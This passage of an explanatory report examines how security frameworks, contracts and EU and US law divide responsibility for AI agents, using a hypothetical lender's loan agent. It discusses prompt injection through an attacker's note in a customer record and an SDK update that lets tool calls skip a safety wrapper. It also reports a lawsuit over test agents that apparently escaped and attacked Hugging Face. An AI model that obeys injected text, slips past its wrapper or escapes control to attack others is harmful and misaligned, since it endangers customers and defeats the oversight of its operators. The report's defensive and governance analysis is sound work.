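In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance acknowledged that the matrix doesn't go far enough for agents. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) explains that the matrix was designed for ordinary AI services. Agents act on their own, delegate work to other agents, keep memories between sessions and use tools that belong to other organisations, and each of these makes it harder to say who is responsible. The new model therefore maps the matrix's ownership entries onto ten layers of an agent system. The Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026)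 sets out those layers, which run from infrastructure and knowledge, through the agent's environment and the execution of its actions, to governance.

The model also introduces an "Agent Owner", who has "ultimate, non-delegable accountability" for everything the agent does, and sets out chains of accountability for work that one agent passes to another. Suppose the loan agent asks a fraud-detection company's agent to check an account, and that agent reads far more than it needs. If the lender is the Agent Owner, it can't answer a complaint by blaming the other company. The Coalition wants one owner for each activity, whereas the Alliance wants one for the whole agent. The lender could use both, since the Agent Owner answers to the customer and the owner of an activity knows which fault to repair.

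### Four parts without owners

Many people credit Anthropic with a third scheme. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into the model, a harness of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment it runs in. Anthropic counts the sandbox as part of the environment rather than the harness. Pik reads this as a division of ownership, in which the provider owns the model and the deploying organisation owns the other three parts.

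Anthropic describes each part as a source of capability and a possible point of oversight, but doesn't assign any part to anyone. It encourages customers to think carefully about tools, data, permissions and environments, but says that defence depends on choices by "every party involved". Anthropic makes harnesses and tools itself, so assigning responsibility by part would not have worked anyway. On Pik's reading, customers would have been responsible for the CoreBreak flaw in AWS's managed harness, although only AWS could repair it. Pik is the technology chief of Backslash, which sells products for the three parts he assigns to customers.

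Anthropic (2026) came closer to assigning duties a month earlier, in a submission to the US standards agency NIST. The submission gives model developers the work of making models more robust. It gives deployers a list of established practices: sandboxing, least-privilege access (an agent holds only the access it needs for its task), monitoring, input and output validation, and audit logs.

Anthropic also argues that the harness and the environment, not the model, determine how much damage an attack can do. In its example, a model that obeys an injected instruction does little harm in a tight sandbox with narrow permissions, but the same model could do serious damage if it had broad file access and a store of credentials. Anthropic concludes that deployers spend too much effort asking whether a model can be compromised and too little asking how much harm would follow. Kodathala's results with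 his gateway support this argument. It also suits a model provider, because it moves attention from the part the provider controls to parts the customer usually configures.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models, divides duties by actor. Developers should anticipate how people will deploy their models and keep working on defences against prompt injection. Deployers should apply infrastructure controls, and users should consider how much they allow an agent to do. The Forum also lists "tooling and harness providers" as a group but assigns them no duties. It uses "developers" in two senses, first for people who build the agent or its underlying system, and a few lines later for those responsible for the model. The lender's engineers fit only the first definition.

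### Four duties in the lender's agent

The table applies each scheme to four jobs in the lender's system. Some entries are inferences, because none of the schemes uses the term "safety wrapper".

| Duty | Coalition for Secure AI | Cloud Security Alliance (matrix) | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting prompt injection | Four parties, each for its own part | All providers filter inputs, and the customer checks them | Model developers, with help from every party | Developers and deployers, while users limit permissions | All divide the duty |
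| Updating the SDK | Framework maker secures the framework; no entry for installing a fix | Providers repair flaws, and the customer checks the repairs | Silent | Silent | Mostly silent |
| Configuring the wrapper | Application developer | Every party sets agent boundaries | Deployer, by implication | Deployer, by implication | Three point to the lender |
| Limiting credentials | Deployer is accountable; platform provider does much of the work | Every party | Deployer | Deployer, while users grant and revoke access | Three point to the lender |

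Prompt injection has the most owners, but there is still a gap in who is responsible for it. The Coalition has a separate table that assigns responsibility for each kind of text that enters the model. It lists retrieved documents as "shared" when a customer builds on a hosted model platform. The lender's customer record, which contains the attacker's note, is close to a retrieved document. The Coalition's scheme therefore gives the riskiest text in this example two owners, despite its one-owner rule. Only the lender can edit the record or restrict who writes in it, so the lender should treat this text as its own responsibility.

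Updating the SDK is the duty most likely to be left without an owner. After CoreBreak, Google's and Vercel's users had to install a new version themselves, yet none of the four schemes clearly assigns this to anyone. The Coalition makes the application developer accountable for "integration security", which could include it. The Alliance's instruction to check a provider's repairs doesn't help when the customer hasn't installed a repair the provider has already published. The guidelines help the lender more if it reads them as an application provider, because it then has to fix vulnerabilities in its own product. The matrix's control for a service bill of materials, a list of a service's components, would also help the lender notice that it uses the affected SDK.

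The Coalition expects framework makers to manage the state of multi-turn workflows securely, and the message history is part of that state. But Strands' maintainers leave the history to the application. The Coalition's text doesn't settle the dispute over Strands, but it gives the lender a reason to ask an SDK's maintainers how they protect the history before choosing it.

The wrapper's settings and the agent's credentials are much more clearly the lender's responsibility, because only the lender knows that its agent needs to read one customer's record and never needs to export a list. If the wrapper allows everything because nobody loaded a policy, its maintainers can be blamed for a poor default, but the lender was responsible for loading the policy.

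### Where a volunteer project fits

Suppose volunteers maintain the lender's wrapper, as they do Apache Magpie. Of the Coalition's roles, theirs is closest to the agentic provider, whose duties include safety controls around tool execution. But the Coalition suggests that customers ask agentic providers for a SOC 2 Type II report. Volunteers can't easily pay for one, and the lender would learn little from it, because the wrapper runs on the lender's machines and the project may have no service to audit.

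The Alliance's guidelines fit a small project no better. They expect providers to hire independent assessors every year and to set up approval chains with senior management, legal teams and compliance officers, none of which a project with five maintainers has. The Frontier Model Forum's label, "tooling and harness providers", is more accurate, but the Forum attaches no duties to it.

In practice, the lender should treat the wrapper as part of its own application. Chuvala, who applies the Coalition's scheme to Claude in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, likewise concludes that using Anthropic's agent SDK doesn't transfer accountability for the application to Anthropic. This must apply even more strongly to volunteers, whom the lender doesn't pay and who disclaim all warranty.

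The volunteers should still give researchers a private way to report flaws, and if they advertise that their wrapper checks every action, they should say when it doesn't. Magpie's list of claims and disclaimers is better evidence for a deployer than an audit report would be. The lender can also read and test the wrapper's code, which it can't do with a hosted model. If the lender needs someone who must respond during an outage, it can pay a company for support or assign one of its own engineers to maintain a copy.

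### Testing the one-owner rule

The best argument for the rule is a duty like the SDK update, which everybody can assume somebody else will do unless one name is written beside it. *What's my role?* identifies three failures: a duty that nobody holds, a duty that two parties hold, and an owner who hasn't been told. The rule addresses only the first two. The Coalition's playbook tries to address the third by having organisations negotiate with their vendors and put the responsibility tables into contracts. But a small lender may not get a large provider to sign such a table, and volunteers have no contract to put it in.

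Chuvala keeps the rule workable by splitting activities into smaller ones. If one company hosts an application and another hosts its model, he treats the application's uptime and the model's availability as separate activities, each with its own owner. This works because either service can fail without the other, and a log will usually record which one did.

Giving each duty one owner works less well when a protection depends on several parties each doing their part. For the wrapper to block a forbidden request, the SDK has to pass the request to it, the lender has to have loaded the rule, and the wrapper has to apply the rule correctly. Each step has a different owner. Suppose an SDK update introduces a new kind of tool call. The SDK's maintainers document a new hook for it, the wrapper works as before on the calls it receives, and the lender's policy is still in place. The new calls go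 unchecked, even though each party can show that it did its job.

The lender can fix this by adding a fourth activity and putting one of its own engineers in charge. The activity is to test, after every update, that each kind of forbidden request fails. The engineer can't repair the SDK or the wrapper, but she can stop the release. A joint protection needs an owner for the combined result as well as one for each part, and the Coalition's examples leave out the owner for the combined result.

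The owner of a duty may also lack the access or information to carry it out. The lender can narrow what its own MCP server returns. But if it connects an email service whose only credential allows reading and sending everything, it is accountable for limiting that access even though only the email company can offer a narrower credential. Anthropic notes that protocols vary in how well they support such fine-grained limits. Without them, the lender can only put its own gateway in front of the service or leave the service unconnected. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection but doesn't know who can write in the lender's notes field.

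Sometimes a duty's owner has the necessary access but can't keep up. Many agents ask a person to approve each action, which makes that person the last check. Pik cites Anthropic's finding that developers approved 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent, and concludes that they approve without reading. That doesn't follow from the figure alone, because most requests may have deserved approval. Still, Anthropic warns that people who face hundreds of actions in a session get used to clicking through. An employee who approves every tool call probably couldn't keep up, though an engineer could handle approving the lender's releases.

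Naming an owner also doesn't set a standard for the work. The Coalition makes the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection but sets no limit on it. Anthropic says that there is no rigorous standard way to compare agents' resistance to injection, and that companies test their own systems by their own methods. If one attack in 50 succeeds against the lender's model, the provider can accept full accountability and still claim to have met its duty. The Coalition also leaves the consequences for an owner that fails to contracts and the law.

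### Who wrote the schemes, and who uses them

Suppliers had a large part in writing these schemes. The Coalition for Secure AI says that Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM contributed to its framework, but that the text doesn't necessarily represent every member's views. Companies that sell AI services had an interest in leaving most duties with the customer, and the lender has seven of the 12 activities. But the lender builds and runs its own agent, so a neutral author might well have given it about as many. The suppliers also made model providers accountable for susceptibility to prompt injection, which they could easily have blamed on the customer's configuration.

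Anthropic's submission, the Frontier Model Forum's brief and the Coalition's framework all leave credentials to the deployer, but the lender shouldn't count them as three independent opinions. The Forum's brief lists the same five practices for deployers as Anthropic's submission did three months earlier, in the same order and almost the same words, and it cites that submission elsewhere. Anthropic also contributed to the Coalition's framework. Leaving credentials to the deployer is still right, because the deployer decides which ones to issue.

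The Cloud Security Alliance, by contrast, has an interest in certification. It runs a public registry, STAR for AI, where companies can publish a self-assessment against the matrix or go on to a third-party audit. A long catalogue in which most controls apply to most suppliers suits certification because each company can be assessed on its own, but it is less useful for deciding which of two companies should act.

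There is little evidence that anyone uses the schemes. The Cloud Security Alliance announced that its matrix had won a 2026 CSO Award, but the award doesn't show that organizations use it. The Coalition's companion website lists planned guides to applying the framework to particular providers, starting with xAI, Azure OpenAI and Google Vertex. Chuvala, a consultant who sells this kind of work, wrote his guide to Claude without endorsement from Anthropic or the Coalition.

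His guide also shows that two companies could adopt the same framework and still disagree about who must do what. He classifies Amazon's Bedrock as infrastructure, while the Coalition lists it as a platform. For a lender that uses Bedrock, his classification would change the owner of retrieved documents from "shared" to the customer alone. He also redefines the Coalition's five levels of human intervention. In the framework, the lowest level is an automated nudge after a minor breach, but in his guide it is a person's approval before the agent acts.

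No published study appears to test whether any of these schemes reduces incidents or speeds up repairs. The Coalition promises that clear accountability "eliminates finger-pointing", but the success measures in the first phase of its playbook measure documentation, such as the share of AI systems an organisation has mapped to the five layers. A better measure would be how long a company takes to install an SDK fix after it is released, compared before and after the company named someone to install it. The lender could collect those times from its own records.

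## What duties do contracts and law assign?

Whether a company owes money to someone harmed by an AI agent depends on the statutes that apply, the contracts between the companies involved, and how carefully each company behaved. A responsibility framework or a wrapper's threat model doesn't settle that question. For example, when Apache Magpie's maintainers put a component out of scope, they tell users what the project promises, but a borrower whose loan record leaks has never read that statement and has no agreement with the project.

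The lender in the earlier examples is a US bank. To bring in European law, suppose it also has an Irish subsidiary, which runs the same agent for Irish borrowers.

### What the suppliers promise

The subsidiary accepts at least two sets of terms when it builds the agent. The terms for the hosted model might be Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* or OpenAI's services agreement (compared here in its May 2025 version). The SDK comes with an open-source licence, which for both Google's ADK and Strands Agents is the Apache License 2.0 (Apache Software Foundation, 2004).

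| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) | Apache License 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None | The service matches its documentation in all material respects | None |
| Limit on liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | No liability, unless the law requires it or the authors agree in writing |
| Claims the supplier covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None |
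| Claims the customer covers | Those about its inputs and data, or about certain prohibited uses | Those about its applications and content, or about use that breaks the agreement | None, unless it sells its own warranty on the software |
| What the agent does | Customer is responsible for all activity under its account | The same | User takes on the risks of using the software |

The limit of 12 months' fees is low compared with what a leak can cost. If the subsidiary pays €4,000 a month for the model, it could recover at most €48,000, even if the provider were entirely at fault. If 5,000 borrowers' records leaked, and sending letters and answering questions cost €20 per borrower, the bill would be €100,000. Both providers also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI lifts that exclusion if it breaks its own security or confidentiality commitments, but the 12-month limit normally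 still applies.

The indemnities matter more than the limit. An indemnity is a promise to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other party. Anthropic will defend a customer sued for copyright or patent infringement, but not one sued because its agent leaked a loan file. The customer must defend Anthropic against claims related to the customer's inputs, and a borrower's record becomes an input when the SDK sends it to the model. If the borrower sued Anthropic over the leak, the lender would probably have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any judgment. The 12-month limit doesn't apply to that promise, but the lender is excused to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's breach or unlawful conduct.

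OpenAI's May 2025 wording is clearer but worse for the lender, because it covers any claim related to the customer's applications, which include the loan agent. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, that version keeps the 12-month limit. The lender should check the indemnity in the version it signs.

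A customer remains responsible even when the provider runs the agent. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users of its own agent products responsible for the actions those agents take "on your behalf" and the content they share. Users must also supervise the agents in proportion to the possible consequences. The clause makes no exception for a fault in OpenAI's harness. If an attacker forged the request, as in the CoreBreak flaws, a customer could argue that the agent didn't act "on your behalf", but that reading is untested.

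Under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic owes no indemnity for beta services and limits its liability for them to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower. A lender that connects its agent to a beta feature therefore gives up most of the little protection it had. Anthropic may also designate "Covered Models", for which it can keep and review inputs and outputs even if the customer has a zero-retention agreement. Magpie's register ties such an agreement to an account credential, but the agreement could stop protecting the data if someone uses the same credential to switch to a Covered Model.

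Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but the Irish subsidiary probably can't. The standard terms allow Anthropic, with 30 days' notice, to change most provisions or end the contract.

The Apache License places almost no duties on users, and it doesn't oblige the SDK's developers to fix flaws, announce them or answer emails. Users are solely responsible for deciding whether the software suits their purpose. The MIT licence, which LangChain uses, has much the same effect. Paying for a model doesn't improve the terms on a free SDK from the same company. OpenAI's service terms apply the same disclaimers and limits to downloaded software as to the hosted service, though an open-source licence can give customers extra rights to use the code.

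These limits apply between the parties to each agreement. The borrower accepted none of them, so they mainly determine who bears the cost after she has been paid.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Legislation can impose a duty that a licence disclaims. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected hardware that companies supply commercially on the EU market. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report exploited flaws began on 11 September 2026.

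Under the Act, a manufacturer must take care when it builds someone else's component into its product, even a free component whose author has no duties. The amount of care required depends on the risk. The manufacturer might check that the component carries the CE marking (the maker's declaration that it meets EU rules), look at its history of security updates, search public databases for known vulnerabilities, or run extra tests. A clean database record is weak evidence that an agent SDK is secure, because it may only mean that nobody has looked for flaws.

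If the manufacturer finds a flaw in a component, it must report the flaw to the component's maintainer and address it in its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share the code. Magpie's triager can close a report about a failing dependency without forwarding it to anyone. A company that sold a wrapper could still use Magpie's labels and call the flaw somebody else's vulnerability, but from December 2027 it would also have to report the flaw to the maintainer and address it in the wrapper.

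This duty covers components "integrated in the product", so whether it covers an SDK depends largely on packaging. A wrapper that ships with the SDK inside clearly integrates it. If the wrapper only hooks into an SDK that the customer installed separately, as Microsoft's toolkit does, the wrapper's maker could argue that the SDK isn't a component of its product. The customer's exposure is the same in both cases. It would be a pity if makers started leaving the SDK out to avoid the duty, since the version they tested is the most likely to work.

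Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including its components, for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. Few agent SDKs have existed that long, so a company that builds on one may have to maintain its own copy.

The reporting duty covers a vulnerability only once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. The manufacturer then has 24 hours to send an early warning to the national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe incidents that affect a product's security have the same first two deadlines. If the duty had applied in August, the makers of the CoreBreak products would apparently have had no exploited vulnerability to report, because trackr.live knew of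 no real attack.

### When a free SDK counts as commercial

The Act largely exempts free software. Volunteers who publish an SDK and earn nothing from it have no duties. Foundations and other organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use count as "open-source software stewards". The Apache Software Foundation fits this description well. Stewards have lighter duties under Article 24. They must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development. Authorities can't fine them for breaches.

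A large company that gives an SDK away is harder to classify. Under the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, a free component counts as commercial only if its original maker monetises it. Regular releases and funding from other companies don't make it commercial. But under another recital, an intention to earn money is a sign of commercial activity, for example when a maker provides a software platform through which it sells other services. Google charges nothing for ADK but sells models and cloud hosting that developers can use with it. If that amounts to monetising ADK, Google has a manufacturer's full duties for it. If not, Google might be a steward, a category that includes businesses that publish free software.

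There are reasonable arguments for both readings. ADK's users can choose another company's model, so they aren't, strictly speaking, paying for the SDK indirectly. But a company with a large security staff is much better able to meet these duties than a volunteer, and it benefits when developers adopt its SDK. Courts haven't settled the question and may not for years.

The lender's duties under the Act also depend on how it delivers the agent. An ordinary website isn't a product under the Act, so the lender probably has no duties for an agent that borrowers use only through its site. If the lender puts the same agent in a mobile app, it is probably a manufacturer, because it has supplied software to the public under its own name. It would then have to check the SDK, report flaws to the SDK's maintainers and supply updates, even though the app is free and the server behind it hasn't changed.

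### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. EU lawmakers adopted it as a companion to the Cyber Resilience Act, which doesn't provide compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers only products placed on the market after that date, so its application to agents is untested.

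The directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over a network, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the maker of a defective component is liable as well as the maker of the finished product. Developers of free software supplied outside a commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds their code into a commercial product can be liable for their mistakes. That seems fair, because the company chose the component and can test it, insure against its failure and raise prices, while a volunteer can do little of this.

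It is again unclear how the rules apply to companies that give software away. The directive exempts non-commercial open-source software but covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business. An SDK that a cloud company publishes to attract customers could fall under either rule.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Warnings count as part of how the maker presents the product, but they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Listing exclusions therefore gives the maker limited protection. If a company sells a wrapper that allows everything when no policy has been loaded, a court could find the wrapper defective even if page 40 of the manual discloses this behavior, particularly since "reasonably foreseeable use" includes ordinary lapses of concentration.

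Safety wrappers may face a stricter test than other software. Under the directive, a court should consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. A wrapper that lets a harmful command through is like a smoke alarm that stays silent, because neither causes the damage by itself. The comparison is easier to make when the vendor advertises a check on every action.

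Under the rules on updates, releasing an improved version doesn't by itself show that the old one was defective, so manufacturers have no reason to delay a repair for fear of admitting fault. But they can be liable if they fail to supply security updates and damage follows.

For the lender, the directive's main limit is the kinds of damage it covers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. The harms a loan agent is most likely to cause are purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination, and these don't trigger liability by themselves. A borrower who is charged a late fee because the agent moved the wrong payment has no claim under the directive, and neither does one whose file was shown to a stranger.

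She would have a much better claim if the lender's mobile app had an agent that organised documents on her phone, and a fault in the SDK made it delete her family photographs. The lender would be liable as the app's manufacturer, even if volunteers wrote the faulty code, and it couldn't use the app's terms to avoid paying her. If she could restore the photographs from a backup at no cost, there might be nothing to compensate.

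### Article 25 of the AI Act

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. High-risk systems include those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Article 25 doesn't require the supplier to accept liability. It also exempts suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model.

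An agent that answers questions and moves payment dates is probably not high-risk. The AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under their own name. If the Irish subsidiary developed the agent further so that it scored loan applicants, the subsidiary would become the provider of a high-risk system and would need an agreement with its model provider. Anthropic's general terms contain no specific promise of technical access or help with the AI Act, so the subsidiary would have to find or negotiate one elsewhere. It would need no agreement for the free SDK, because of an exemption that spares volunteers paperwork they couldn't handle. The exemption also leaves the lender without a right to information about the code that runs its tools.

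The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A lender should therefore check the current date before making plans.

### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations divide responsibilities clearly among themselves and their suppliers, but it leaves the organisation that deploys an agent accountable for what the agent does.

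The United States has no general federal statute that divides liability for agents, so most disputes would depend on contracts, negligence law, consumer protection law and the states' data-breach laws. One pending case may clarify what a developer owes to third parties. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance over test agents that escaped and attacked Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on the claims. They concern agents that OpenAI was running itself, not agents that a customer had deployed.

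### A leak through a free SDK

Suppose that in January 2027 the Irish subsidiary installs an update to its free SDK, and the new version skips the wrapper for one kind of tool call. Over a weekend, the agent on the subsidiary's website shows 300 borrowers other people's loan records. The borrowers asked ordinary questions, and nobody attacked the agent.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, matters most here. It has applied since 2018 and is older than any of the laws above. The Product Liability Directive does not affect claims under the GDPR.

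| Source of duties | Who must report | Who must repair | Who owes compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The lender | The lender must make its own system secure | The lender, unless it proves that it wasn't responsible |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The SDK's publisher, if it is a manufacturer | The same publisher, from December 2027 | Nobody |
| Product Liability Directive | Nobody | Nobody directly | Nobody, for a leak alone |
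| Model provider's terms | Nobody, unless the account was compromised | Nobody | Possibly the lender, to the provider |
| SDK's licence | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The lender decides why and how it uses borrowers' data, which makes it the "controller" under the GDPR. It has 72 hours after learning of the leak to notify the Irish data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the affected borrowers if the risk to them is high, which may well be the case because strangers have seen their debts. As a financial firm, it may have to send a separate report to its financial supervisor under DORA.

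The SDK's publisher can have a duty to report only if it is a manufacturer, which volunteers aren't. A company that sells or otherwise monetises the SDK is a manufacturer, but it has no exploited vulnerability to report, because no malicious actor was involved. It might have to report the leak as a severe incident affecting the product's security. However, it may not know about the leak unless the lender gets in touch, and in January 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act won't oblige a bank with only a website to do so. The lender should tell the publisher anyway, because the publisher will also produce the next version the lender installs.

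In January 2027 nobody will have a clear legal duty to repair the SDK. The GDPR requires the lender to keep its own processing secure, which it can do within minutes by restoring the previous version or switching the agent off. From December 2027 a manufacturer would have to fix the SDK for all its users. If volunteers maintain the SDK, they still wouldn't have to fix it, so its other users would depend on their goodwill.

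The borrowers would turn to the lender for compensation. Under the GDPR, a person can claim for distress as well as financial loss, but she has to show that she suffered some damage. In December 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that fear that leaked data will be misused can count as damage. It also held that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate, though a leak alone doesn't prove that it was inadequate.

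The lender would point to its wrapper, its policies and the SDK's good record. A borrower's lawyer would ask whether anyone tested the update before it went live. If one of the lender's engineers had tried each kind of forbidden request after the update, she would have found the gap on Friday. No court appears to have decided whether appropriate security for an agent includes such a test. The test takes little work and the danger is well documented, so the lender would be unwise to rely on a court excusing its failure to run one.

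The lender can't pass the claim to the SDK's developers under the GDPR. They never handled the data, so they are neither controllers nor processors (companies that handle data on a controller's behalf). The model provider is probably a processor, but it is liable only if it breached its own duties or went against the lender's lawful instructions. Here it received a question and returned a tool request, as it was supposed to. The licence is an obstacle to a contract claim against the developers. A negligence claim might survive if they were extremely careless, because the Apache License allows for liability that the law imposes, but the lender would have to explain why it used untested free code to serve its customers.

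A borrower who became ill might also claim under the Product Liability Directive, which covers medically recognised psychological harm. She could suffer such harm if her employer learned of her debts through the leak. Two legal questions are open. A court might decide that the directive doesn't cover psychological harm caused by a privacy breach, although the recital rules out privacy infringements only "by themselves". It might also decide that the lender provides a service and not a product. She would then have to claim against whoever supplied the defective software commercially, and there might be no such company if the SDK came from volunteers.

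The lender therefore bears nearly all the cost of a mistake it didn't make. If it wants someone else to share that cost, it has to arrange this before the leak. The Apache License allows any company to sell support or a warranty for the SDK, as long as the seller alone takes on the obligation and protects the original authors from resulting claims. The lender could buy such a warranty, or pay for a wrapper whose vendor accepts liability in writing when a check fails to run. It should compare the vendor's liability limit with the cost of writing to every borrower, since a warranty capped at a year's fees would cover little of that cost.
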